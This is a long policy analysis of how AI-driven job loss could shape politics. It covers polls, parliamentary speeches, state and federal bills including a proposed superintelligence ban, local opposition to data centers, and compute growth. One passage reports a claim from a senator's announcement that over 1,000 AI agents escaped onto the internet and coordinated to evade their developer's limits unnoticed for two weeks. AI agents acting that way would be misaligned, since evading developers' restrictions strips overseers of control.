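People who encounter AI in real life also see its benefits. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom used generative AI. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk, and it made them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. People with these views would favor compensating workers over restricting AI, which AI companies could easily accept. But the participants only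 tried a tool for a few minutes, and people who lose a job to AI may react very differently.

Young adults have the most direct experience of AI's effect on jobs so far, given the hiring gap that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors found. In an August survey by Axios and Generation Lab, cited by Berkowitz, more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were also more worried than people over 60 about how fast AI is developing. Age affects opinions in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that job loss caused the worry. Even if it did, AI has not yet become a leading issue.

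Which error is larger probably depends on the size of the shock. In the small shock, most people would hear about job loss only in the news and its cause would stay disputed, so polls would overstate what people were prepared to demand. In the large shock, nearly everyone would know someone out of work, and survey answers from 2024 or 2026 would be a poor guide to how angry people were.

Surveys may also be a better guide to people's aims than to the laws they would accept. Respondents can choose only from the options that researchers list. In a crisis, politicians would choose the options, and a voter who only wanted her job back might support a cap on compute because it was one of them.

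## What parties and lawmakers have done so far

So far, most politicians who talk about AI and jobs have called for more AI. The rules that protect workers restrict how employers use it. One prominent American bill would stop the training of more capable models, but its sponsors justify it on grounds of safety rather than jobs.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not China.

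Speeches about AI and work are rare and come in many languages, so the researchers searched in two stages. They first used lists of words for AI and automation to find 19,411 speeches, many of which had nothing to do with work. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select the 5,317 that connected the technology to jobs, wages, skills, control over workers or, more loosely, productivity. The model also labeled whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to work or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. A speech could get two labels for each question. The researchers didn't give the model the speaker's party, though some speeches must have revealed it.

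The model's labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the lead human coder's on 98 percent of 538 speeches. They matched a second coder's on 86 percent of 190 speeches chosen because they were difficult.

The 5,317 speeches on AI and work are only about one in every 285, but their share is growing. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of them that dealt with work rose from 18 to 34 percent. These figures imply that the share of all speeches dealing with AI and work tripled, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

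The table shows what the speakers wanted. The topics in the last column come from a rougher automatic grouping, so their exact shares are less reliable.

| Response | Share of all responses | Most common topics |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting AI and investing in it | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39%), help with adoption (31%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright and creative work (36%), safeguards against displacement (27%) |
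| Training people | 20.6% | Retraining employees (46%), AI talent and research (29%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64%), shorter working hours (36%) |

Coding errors are far too small to explain the gap between 55 percent and 2 percent. Even the figure for restriction overstates how much politicians are doing about job loss, because its largest topic is copyright. Safeguards against displacement make up about 6 percent of all responses (27 percent of 21.8 percent). AI infrastructure and industrial strategy, a smaller topic within the first row, make up about 9 percent.

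Infrastructure, national investment and research talent are also the topics most directly related to frontier development, and spending on them would speed it up. The main topics under restriction do not include a limit on training more capable models.

Parties of all kinds give the subject about the same attention but disagree about what AI means for workers. Among speeches with a clear view, roughly nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right presented it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of their speeches and as a threat in about a third (some speeches did both). Greens presented it as a threat more often than as an opportunity, and social democrats did both about equally often.

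The proposals mostly followed from these views. Only the radical left mainly wanted to restrict AI. Greens were evenly split between restricting and promoting it, and social democrats, historically the parties of organized labor, more often wanted to promote it than restrict it.

The radical right's position is the most surprising. Exposure to industrial robots won these parties votes in Western Europe, yet in parliament they talk about AI much as conservatives do. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that nationalists are more comfortable talking about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workplace regulation. These parties are therefore helping to speed up AI-driven automation.

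Parties in government were also friendlier to AI than parties in opposition, even after accounting for ideology, country and year. A party that attacks AI in opposition may well soften its position once voters hold it responsible for growth, though this finding doesn't prove that taking office changes parties' views.

### What the speeches can predict

These speeches are a reasonable guide to how parties would handle the small shock, because politicians gave them in roughly that situation. They show which arguments each party uses first and which parties would have to change position to create a majority for restriction. In most of the countries studied, the radical left would need support from social democrats or part of the right. Speakers in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, were among those who most strongly emphasized AI's opportunities.

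The speeches are a much weaker guide to how lawmakers would respond to a larger shock. The figure for compensation may be low only because few people have yet lost jobs to AI. Governments can also adopt, within weeks, a policy that parliament had barely discussed. In March 2020, the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers sent home because of the pandemic, which nobody would have predicted by counting speeches in 2019.

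Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible displacement could strengthen demands for compensation, deepen the conflict on the left or give the radical right a new cause. The last would matter most because it would break up the current majority for promoting AI. Demand for such a cause may already exist, since radical-right voters in Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey also wanted stricter workplace rules when AI destroyed jobs. A party could adopt that demand without changing the rest of its program, and readers of the speeches from 2023 to 2026 would have had no warning of the change.

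### Laws on how employers use AI

For *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andy Hall used AI agents to compile the AI bills that American state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. As of May 2026, most of the bills dealt with subjects other than work, especially child safety and schools. The bills about work were modest, and most would limit how employers monitor their staff or when software may make decisions such as whom to hire or fire.

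Democrats focused mostly on these limits, usually to ensure fair treatment at work rather than to preserve jobs. Such a law can keep an algorithm from firing a warehouse worker on its own, but the company may still replace the whole department with AI. Illinois, for example, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal.

Republican bills tended to address jobs more directly, but they were meant to gather information. They would collect data, encourage employers to report AI's effects on jobs, and coordinate workforce planning. In November 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a federal bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Its stated purpose concerns jobs, but it would not restrict the use or development of AI.

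Reporting could still affect the politics, because the backlash Hall predicts depends on the public blaming AI. Official figures would make it easier to blame AI if it were causing the job losses, and could protect AI companies if it weren't.

Hall expects a real backlash to bring punitive measures, but he found no bill in Congress or the states that used such measures to address the mass job displacement AI executives predict. Even politicians who campaign on job loss don't necessarily want to restrict AI. The Working Families Party, a left-wing party that often supports Democrats, proposed a program to place people in union jobs, according to QOSHE's *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Such a program would not restrict employers' use of AI or the training of new models. More than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives backed the party's proposals.

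### Bills to stop development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict frontier development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced it on September 3, 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

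*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. A system would also count if someone could easily modify it to do so. The act would ban such AI permanently. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no threshold for "advanced", so it is unclear which training runs would have to stop. Companies that violated the act would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

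*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, gives loss of control as the reason for the ban and lists incidents in which AI escaped its developers' restrictions. In one, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's limits, and the company took almost two weeks to notice. The announcement also warns of bioweapons but doesn't mention jobs.

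In October 2025, Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade (Chueri and Törnberg). Workers' share of the gains was one stated reason for his bill to pause new data centers, alongside safety and electricity prices (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). But he and Casar argued for banning the most capable systems solely because of their danger. They may have thought this the better argument, since a ban on future models wouldn't bring back jobs already lost to existing ones.

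The ban would affect jobs anyway, because AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks could also replace most workers. Banning it would therefore prevent much of the displacement in Sanders's report. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the act would criminalize today's AI. If so, it would restrict deployment as well.

The act has not become law. In November, according to the same Reason article, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. The proposal, so far only a stated priority, would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It would remove one of the main ways development could accelerate, but would not restrict the use of existing models. Casar's case against superintelligence was about control, and the same concern presumably motivates this proposal.

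### The White House, China and campaign money

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override a veto. On November 19, 2026, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, Reuters had quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

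That condition reflects the main argument against restricting development. The argument is that if American companies stop training better models and Chinese companies don't, the dangerous systems will be built anyway and the United States will have less say over them. American workers could still lose their jobs, either to Chinese models or because Chinese firms using those models take their employers' customers.

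This is a strong argument against one country halting development alone, but a weaker one against rules for employers, because such rules would still let American companies train the best models in the world. Politicians also apply the argument to deployment, saying that an economy slow to adopt AI will fall behind. When the speakers studied by Chueri and Törnberg presented AI as an opportunity for work, their most common topic was competitiveness and innovation, at 38 percent.

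In at least one dispute over how to use existing machines, an organized group of voters has already outweighed the threat from China. The dockworkers' union blocked full port automation even though, as Leicht points out in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, America's rivals already had automated ports.

Sanders and Casar try to answer the stronger version by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), an interview with Leicht, similarly says in its introduction that pausing AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. Either approach depends on China agreeing, and job loss in America would give China no reason to agree.

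China promotes AI while giving jobs some protection. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, but also calls for assessing the risks to employment and steering innovation toward uses that create jobs. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published that December, arbitrators found that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man whose work it had automated, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI. These protections apply to the deployment of AI, and they suggest that a government can protect particular workers and still race to build better models, which makes rivalry with China a poor argument against similar protections in America.

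AI companies and their investors are also spending on elections. The super PAC Leading the Future, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its targets was the congressional candidate Alex Bores, though Hall judged his AI proposals significantly less extreme than ideas Anthropic and OpenAI had floated. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Google and Meta launched a super PAC for California. State law there could directly regulate the training of frontier models. Anthropic, by contrast, has given $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

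Such money probably has the most influence while few voters care about AI, because a candidate then has little to gain by defying the donors. After a wave of layoffs, voters would weigh the same advertisements against what they had seen at work, and candidates might attack opponents for taking donations from AI companies.

### Could job loss split the coalition behind fast development?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued since early 2025 that jobs will probably replace safety and competition with China as the main subject of AI politics. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he reasons that people notice when they or their friends lose work and vote on it, and that parties have long practice in promising jobs. He also notes that reporters repeatedly asked about unemployment when Trump and the heads of three technology companies presented the Stargate data center project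 in January 2025.

Politicians could respond with old remedies, such as job guarantees or bans on automating particular tasks. Leicht adds that they could also withdraw the support that AI companies now receive, including quick permits, help with energy supply and public-private partnerships. Job losses would then affect frontier development more directly than through any workplace law. Withdrawing support would make compute slower and more expensive to build, and governments could often do it without passing a law.

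The support currently comes from two groups that agree about AI partly by accident. Trump's populist followers expect it to bring jobs and growth. The "tech right", executives and investors who moved toward the Republicans, wants faster progress and considers slowing down almost unconscionable. At the Stargate event, Trump promised American jobs, while OpenAI's Sam Altman, who stood beside him, is known to expect disruption severe enough to require a new social contract. Leicht argues that the two groups would want different things once voters started losing work.

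He treats a December 2024 dispute over visas for skilled foreign workers as a trial run. The populists wanted to protect American workers even if that slowed growth somewhat, and the tech right wanted to hire the best engineers from anywhere. The tech right partly prevailed, which is evidence that the coalition can disagree about jobs without splitting. But few voters felt the effects of those visas, and many more would feel mass layoffs.

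People who want to slow AI for safety reasons might form a new coalition with displaced workers, as some hope. In California, safety advocates have already sought the support of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Leicht warns that allying with workers would make it harder for safety advocates to win over the tech right, while allying with the tech right would expose them to the backlash.

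According to Leicht, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that software development was already being automated without much opposition. Leicht replied that there was little data to show that programming tools had displaced anyone yet, and that the test would come with more capable agents. Mowshowitz also objected that the politics of jobs hardly matters compared with superintelligence. Leicht replied that politics affects how fast developers can build such systems, and under what rules.

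The second reply seems right, because a system that doesn't exist yet can't protect its builders from losing a permit. The first looks weaker than it did, because AI still ranks near the bottom of voters' concerns even though agents have since become far more capable and young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground. Mowshowitz's observation has held up through this small shock, but there hasn't been a larger one to test it.

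TheZvi's *AI #100* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that partial displacement would be so explosive. He considers AI that automates 30 percent of tasks and then stops improving. He expects that society would be much richer, could support displaced workers generously for a while, and would return to roughly full employment within about five years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would worry more about this case than about one in which everyone was in the same position. Amodei's concern is more relevant to predicting politics, because five years is longer than a presidential term and the workers who turned to the radical right in Europe lived in some of the world's most generous welfare states.

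Leicht later became more doubtful about the split. In *AI & Jobs*, written after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, he expects Democrats to turn against AI over jobs while Republicans mostly don't. He argues that a party can't easily campaign against a technology that spread while it was in power, and that Republicans would risk losing donors from the industry. The most exposed workers also lean toward the Democrats. Republicans could point to construction work on data centers and present the change as a shift from office jobs to manual ones. He calls it "mistaken" to count on job loss to produce support for strong AI regulation.

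If he is right, the effect on development depends on who wins elections. Democrats who campaigned against AI could withdraw federal support for it after taking power, but until then Republicans would have even more reason to defend it.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said a political crisis would take much less than Hall's two-point rise in unemployment. He thought a few local cases would be enough, such as a company that collapsed, blamed AI and put 20,000 people out of work. He expected that parents across the country would then worry about their children's careers and that politicians would have a strong incentive to amplify the story. He also predicted that the 2026 midterms would stay fairly quiet on AI, which the polls suggest was correct, and that both parties would feel they had to act in 2027.

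Later events cast doubt on the lower threshold. Employers attributed almost 21,000 layoffs to AI in November 2026 alone, and no crisis followed. But those cuts were spread over many companies, and a single collapse might get far more attention.

Even if the crisis came that easily, the measures Leicht discusses for it would barely affect frontier development. He wants governments to get better data from AI companies, to stop taxing human work more heavily than spending on AI, and perhaps to subsidize the hiring of young office workers. Elsewhere in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he describes very fast AI progress as partly self-limiting, because greater speed provokes more backlash. A government that responded to the backlash with hiring subsidies would weaken this limit by calming voters who might otherwise have demanded something harsher, and AI companies could keep training.

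## Whether opposition to data centers has slowed AI

Governments have hardly tried to limit the training of AI models, but hundreds of American communities have restricted the data centers where companies train and run them. Opposition to data centers is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether public anger can affect the supply of compute for frontier development. It is weaker evidence of how job loss creates anger, because most opponents of data centers have other complaints.

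### The votes of November 2026

Cameron reports a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count showing that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in the midterm elections went against development. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on charter restrictions on the largest facilities. All ten approved them, several with more than 70 percent of the vote. Opposition extended beyond Democrats. *Trump's AI push collides with data center backlash* (Long, 2026) reports that of 20 communities about to vote on a ban or pause, 13 were in Republican-led districts.

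Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so the results probably overstate opposition in an average town. But polls had also shown opposition growing. In one cited by Semafor, 71 percent of voters opposed a data center near their home, up from 42 percent nine months earlier.

Candidates noticed the opposition to data centers. Levy (2026) reports in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* that, of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation of data centers and 12 supported bans or moratoria. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pushed him into supporting one. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers.

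It is harder to say that data centers decided these races. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports Newsweek's finding that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But Democrats won both houses of Congress that night, and many Republicans would have lost whatever they thought of data centers. Levy also reports that the subject wasn't among the top issues for most voters. This fits the polls on AI in general, and it means an issue that matters little to most voters nationally can still decide a vote in a particular town.

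### Moratoria and milder rules

Communities had enacted roughly 400 moratoria and bans before the election, according to Long. At the state level, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs that tracks local opposition, counted moratorium proposals in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026. Few have become law. The table shows the status of some of the main proposals.

| Place | Proposal | Status |
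|---|---|---|
| New York | Temporary moratorium on large new data centers | Adopted |
| Maine | Statewide moratorium | Governor vetoed it; her elected successor favors a pause |
| Georgia | Statewide pause | Governor-elect favors it |
| Texas | Moratorium until the legislature acts | Governor-elect called for it during the campaign |
| Congress | Nationwide moratorium, proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Not passed |

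Texas had already slowed data center approvals under its outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who once called the state the epicenter of AI development. In August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid. Parekh (2026), whose newsletter summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the number of halted approvals at about 1,800.

Other states have tried to shift costs from ordinary customers to data centers. The Week's *The data center backlash* notes that Florida barred utilities from passing data centers' costs on to ordinary customers. Virginia's regulator told the utility Dominion Energy to make large new customers contribute to the substations and power lines built for them. These rules make data centers more expensive but don't block them, and a company about to spend billions on chips can usually afford the extra cost.

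A data center moratorium would restrict both frontier development and deployment, because the same building can be used to train AI models and to run them. AI companies would decide which to cut. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by contrast, distinguishes training from use.

### How many projects have stopped

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted figures on disrupted projects. The averages in the last column come from dividing its totals.

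| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones, so a $10 billion campus that opens six months late adds as much as one that never opens. They also include projects that developers move to another county. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began a few weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

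*AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the affected projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter of 2026. The share across the whole industry may be lower, because a group that studies opposition is more likely to hear about projects that people oppose. The falling average suggests that opposition has spread from a few enormous campuses to more ordinary ones. The total value also fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

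### Electricity bills, water and jobs

More people worry about electricity bills than about jobs. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that 77 percent of respondents thought data centers would raise electricity costs, while half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Capital alone no longer clears a site'*, reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley names affordability, the environment and quality of life as the main sources of resistance.

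In dry places, water is the main concern. Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter in New Mexico, near the Mexican border, and an environmental group has challenged the state's approval of wells for it. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes the same worry among farmers and ranchers there. Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, said his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory because ranchers everywhere were afraid for their water.

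Some of the anger is about who gets public money. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, which may soon cost the state $3.3 billion. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who closed their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. Opponents could easily add lost jobs to this populist complaint.

Most lists of reasons for opposing data centers already include concern about jobs, usually near the end. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* lists it after energy bills, noise and water. The Semafor article notes that young people, apparently hurt most by the weak entry-level job market, are the most strongly opposed to AI. But nobody seems to have measured how many opponents would accept a data center if AI didn't threaten anyone's job.

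Supporters also argue that data centers create jobs. President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data center, because of the jobs and the taxes. A town that had just lost its main employer might agree, though its support might fade once construction ended and most of the workers left. Mass job loss could therefore make some places more willing to host data centers while turning the country as a whole against them.

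Someone who fears losing an office job to AI has more reason to oppose data centers than immigration, because AI needs computers to do that job. But blocking one data center would do little to protect the job, because the model can run in another state.

### Is this ordinary opposition to building?

People have long fought power lines, wind farms and apartment blocks near their homes, and data centers may simply be the latest target, in which case opponents mainly want them built somewhere else. The Financial Times' *Is AI the new fracking?* compares the backlash with earlier "Nimbyism" (from "not in my backyard") against energy projects. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Long, says someone can want America to lead in AI and still have doubts about a particular development in their community. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reports that investors often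 see the opposition as a misunderstanding that better information can correct.

Nimbyism doesn't quite explain the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Sixty-four percent opposed the rapid construction of data centers in general, and 57 percent opposed one in their own community. If people objected only to having data centers nearby, the second figure should be higher. The word "rapid" may account for part of the difference. But a petition against one project in Tennessee also collected more than 500,000 signatures, far more than the number of people who could plausibly live close enough to hear it. Brookings calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future.

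Local complaints are easier to settle than objections to job loss. Morgan Stanley distinguishes problems that a developer can solve through design, such as water use, from "societal objections" that it can't. A developer can recycle its cooling water, build its own power plant and pay the community the "dividend" that Trump suggested shortly before the election, but none of this reduces the threat that AI poses to jobs such as accounting. If job loss became the main reason for opposition, the industry's usual ways of winning consent would probably work less well than they do now.

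### Has compute grown more slowly?

There is no clear sign yet that opposition to data centers has slowed AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, but that was before most Americans had heard of data centers. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

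The largest sites have grown even faster. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's data.

These figures are weaker evidence about the opposition's effect than they seem. Chips are sold worldwide, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall in American construction. The delay between approving a data center and using it is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that a typical large data center takes one or two years to build and a very large one takes two or three. Most chips sold in 2026 therefore went into buildings that developers had planned before the opposition became a national movement. The projects that communities blocked in 2026 would mostly have opened between 2027 and 2029, so any resulting shortfall in compute will appear in those years.

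### Power shortages

Even a slowdown in those years might have another cause, such as a shortage of electricity. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Currence that perhaps half of the data centers due to open in 2026 will be late. Denning blames trouble getting electricity as well as local resistance. In some regions, a new connection to the grid takes five to seven years. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to have 38 gigawatts less power than they need between 2026 and 2028 unless developers find quicker sources, such as gas turbines and fuel cells. By comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

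The size of AI projects also slows them down. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because the developer has to wait for larger buildings, then power plants and eventually chip factories.

Power shortages and opposition are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Scarce electricity raises bills, which angers residents, who oppose the power lines that would relieve the shortage. But if a project could not have gotten electricity until 2030 anyway, a one-year moratorium in 2026 may not delay it.

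Many blocked projects might never have opened anyway. When Abbott ordered his audit, Texas had more than 474 gigawatts of pending requests for grid connections, about 90 percent of them for data centers. That is more than 200 times OpenAI's capacity, so most of these data centers will presumably never be built. Blocking them would reduce the value of announced projects far more than it would reduce anyone's compute.

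### Moving and shrinking

Developers can also build in other states. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* reports that 75 percent of the data centers under construction and 80 percent of those planned are in mostly Republican states. A moratorium in New York therefore affects a small part of the industry. Investors told Axios that plenty of states would still allow new projects or expansions of existing ones.

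However, relocating gets harder as restrictions spread. Texas, Georgia and Ohio have attracted many data centers, and all three have just elected Democratic governors who promised tighter rules. Data Center Watch has found opposition groups in every state but Hawaii, and Jacobs reports that it now tracks similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Each move also takes time, because the developer needs new land, new permits and a new place in the queue for electricity.

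Developers can also get around opposition by building smaller data centers. Morgan Stanley finds that opposition rises faster than project size, and several rules apply only above a threshold, such as 50 megawatts in New York and a proposed 100 megawatts in Delaware. The bank advises developers to stay under these limits where they can.

Small sites suit deployment better than frontier development. A company can answer customers' requests from dozens of scattered buildings, but the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips working closely together. Epoch AI notes that bigger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. Companies can link several sites into one training run, but this makes training somewhat slower and more complex. Limits on data center size are therefore one of the few existing policies that could hold back the training of AI models more than their use,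 although nobody seems to have designed them for that purpose.

### Who would go without chips

A shortage of compute wouldn't affect all users equally. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Much of the rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and social media recommendation systems.

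The leading labs can therefore expand by outbidding others even if no one builds new data centers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of that year, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Higher prices leave universities and start-ups without chips that companies with fast-growing revenue can still afford.

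This protection won't last if the labs' compute keeps growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world's total has tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20 percent of the total and keep growing at OpenAI's rate have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. The labs would then have few other users left to outbid, at about the time the projects blocked in 2026 should have been opening.

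### Converting missing compute into lost time

Because compute grows so quickly, even a large shortfall sets the industry back by months rather than years. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a share *s* of it goes missing, the delay in months is

12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

The table uses *g* = 2.5, from Epoch AI's estimate for new chips. The total stock of chips approaches the same growth rate if sales keep growing steadily. The setbacks are illustrative.

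| Setback | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10 percent of compute missing, once | 1.4 months |
| 30 percent missing, once | 4.7 months |
| 50 percent missing, once | 9.1 months |
| Growth of 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, for two years | 5.8 months |
| Growth of 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, for two years | 13.4 months |

In the fourth row, compute grows to 4 times its starting level in two years instead of 6.25 times, which leaves it 36 percent lower. The calculation assumes that growth then returns to 2.5-fold a year. If it stayed at 2-fold a year, the gap would keep widening, so a lasting change in the growth rate matters more than any single wave of cancellations.

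Data Center Watch's figures give a very rough idea of which row is realistic. Opposition disrupted projects worth $198 billion in the first half of 2026, or almost $400 billion a year at that pace. This is about half of the $785 billion that the ratings agency Moody's expects six large American companies to invest in 2026. About 10 percent of new compute would be lost if developers eventually built or replaced four-fifths of the disrupted projects, and about 30 percent if they built or replaced only two-fifths. Both percentages are probably too high, because the value of a project covers several years of construction and many of the projects were speculative.

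The effect on frontier development also depends on who bears the shortfall. Suppose the leading labs use 40 percent of all compute and the world is 10 percent short. The labs lose no time if other users absorb the whole shortfall, but if the labs absorb it all, they are short by a quarter and lose 3.8 months. Better training methods could make up for some of this, though researchers also need compute to find those methods.

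### What the banks expect

After the election, Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan Asset Management called the results a defeat for AI construction, according to Cameron. She expects longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays, but noted that earlier attempts to slow construction had been temporary or had "struggled to advance". In June, the bank's research arm had described the surge in AI investment as durable and increasingly profitable, according to Fortune.

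In August, Morgan Stanley said it didn't expect a nationwide moratorium, because that would weaken the United States against China. It thought the federal government would keep supporting construction with easier permits and industrial incentives, and it considered Texas's audit more likely to disrupt schedules than to destroy demand. But it warned that developers now have to treat local resistance as a serious risk, like shortages of land, power or labor.

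Despite their contrasting headlines, Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan both expect companies to keep building, but more slowly and at greater cost, as in the upper rows of the table. J.P. Morgan's emphasis on delay deserves more weight because Morgan Stanley made its forecast before Democrats won Congress and several large states. Trump can still veto a federal moratorium, but not local zoning decisions in states such as Ohio.

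Opposition to data centers would probably have to scare investors to cause a larger setback. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that people in the industry fear that fewer data centers would leave AI companies short of compute and lead investors to doubt valuations that depend on relentless growth. The investment bank Jefferies has already said that canceled projects are "sapping confidence", according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*. Because companies increasingly borrow to pay for construction, a few hundred local votes could hurt the industry more by worrying lenders than by blocking data centers.

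## Where money and talent go when jobs are lost

If investors and lenders turned cautious, AI companies would have to pay for new data centers out of their own income. By late 2026, most of the biggest spenders no longer earned enough to do that. Mass job loss could shrink or widen the shortfall, and it would also change whom the companies can hire.

### Do layoffs pay for AI?

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), its head of personnel wrote that the cuts would "allow us to offset the other investments we're making".

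Meta's savings from job cuts offset only a small part of its capital spending. When reports put the coming cut at about 16,000 jobs, Bank of America estimated that it would save up to $8 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable. At up to $500,000 per job, the 8,000 jobs Meta did cut should save up to $4 billion a year. Meta plans capital spending of about $140 billion in 2026, so $4 billion would pay for about ten days of it.

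Meta had far more money available from pausing share buybacks and borrowing than from cutting jobs. Meta (2026) reported that it bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. It also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. Each amount is more than ten times what the job cuts would save in six months. The cuts also cost $1.18 billion in severance. Total costs kept rising, and in the third quarter they were almost $21 billion higher than a year earlier, while operating profit was 37 percent lower (Meta, 2026).

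The savings are larger relative to free cash flow, the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending. Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier, so another $1 billion would have more than doubled it. Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) describes such cuts as a way to protect profit margins and reassure investors. Layoffs may therefore help a company keep investors' support for spending that the savings couldn't cover.

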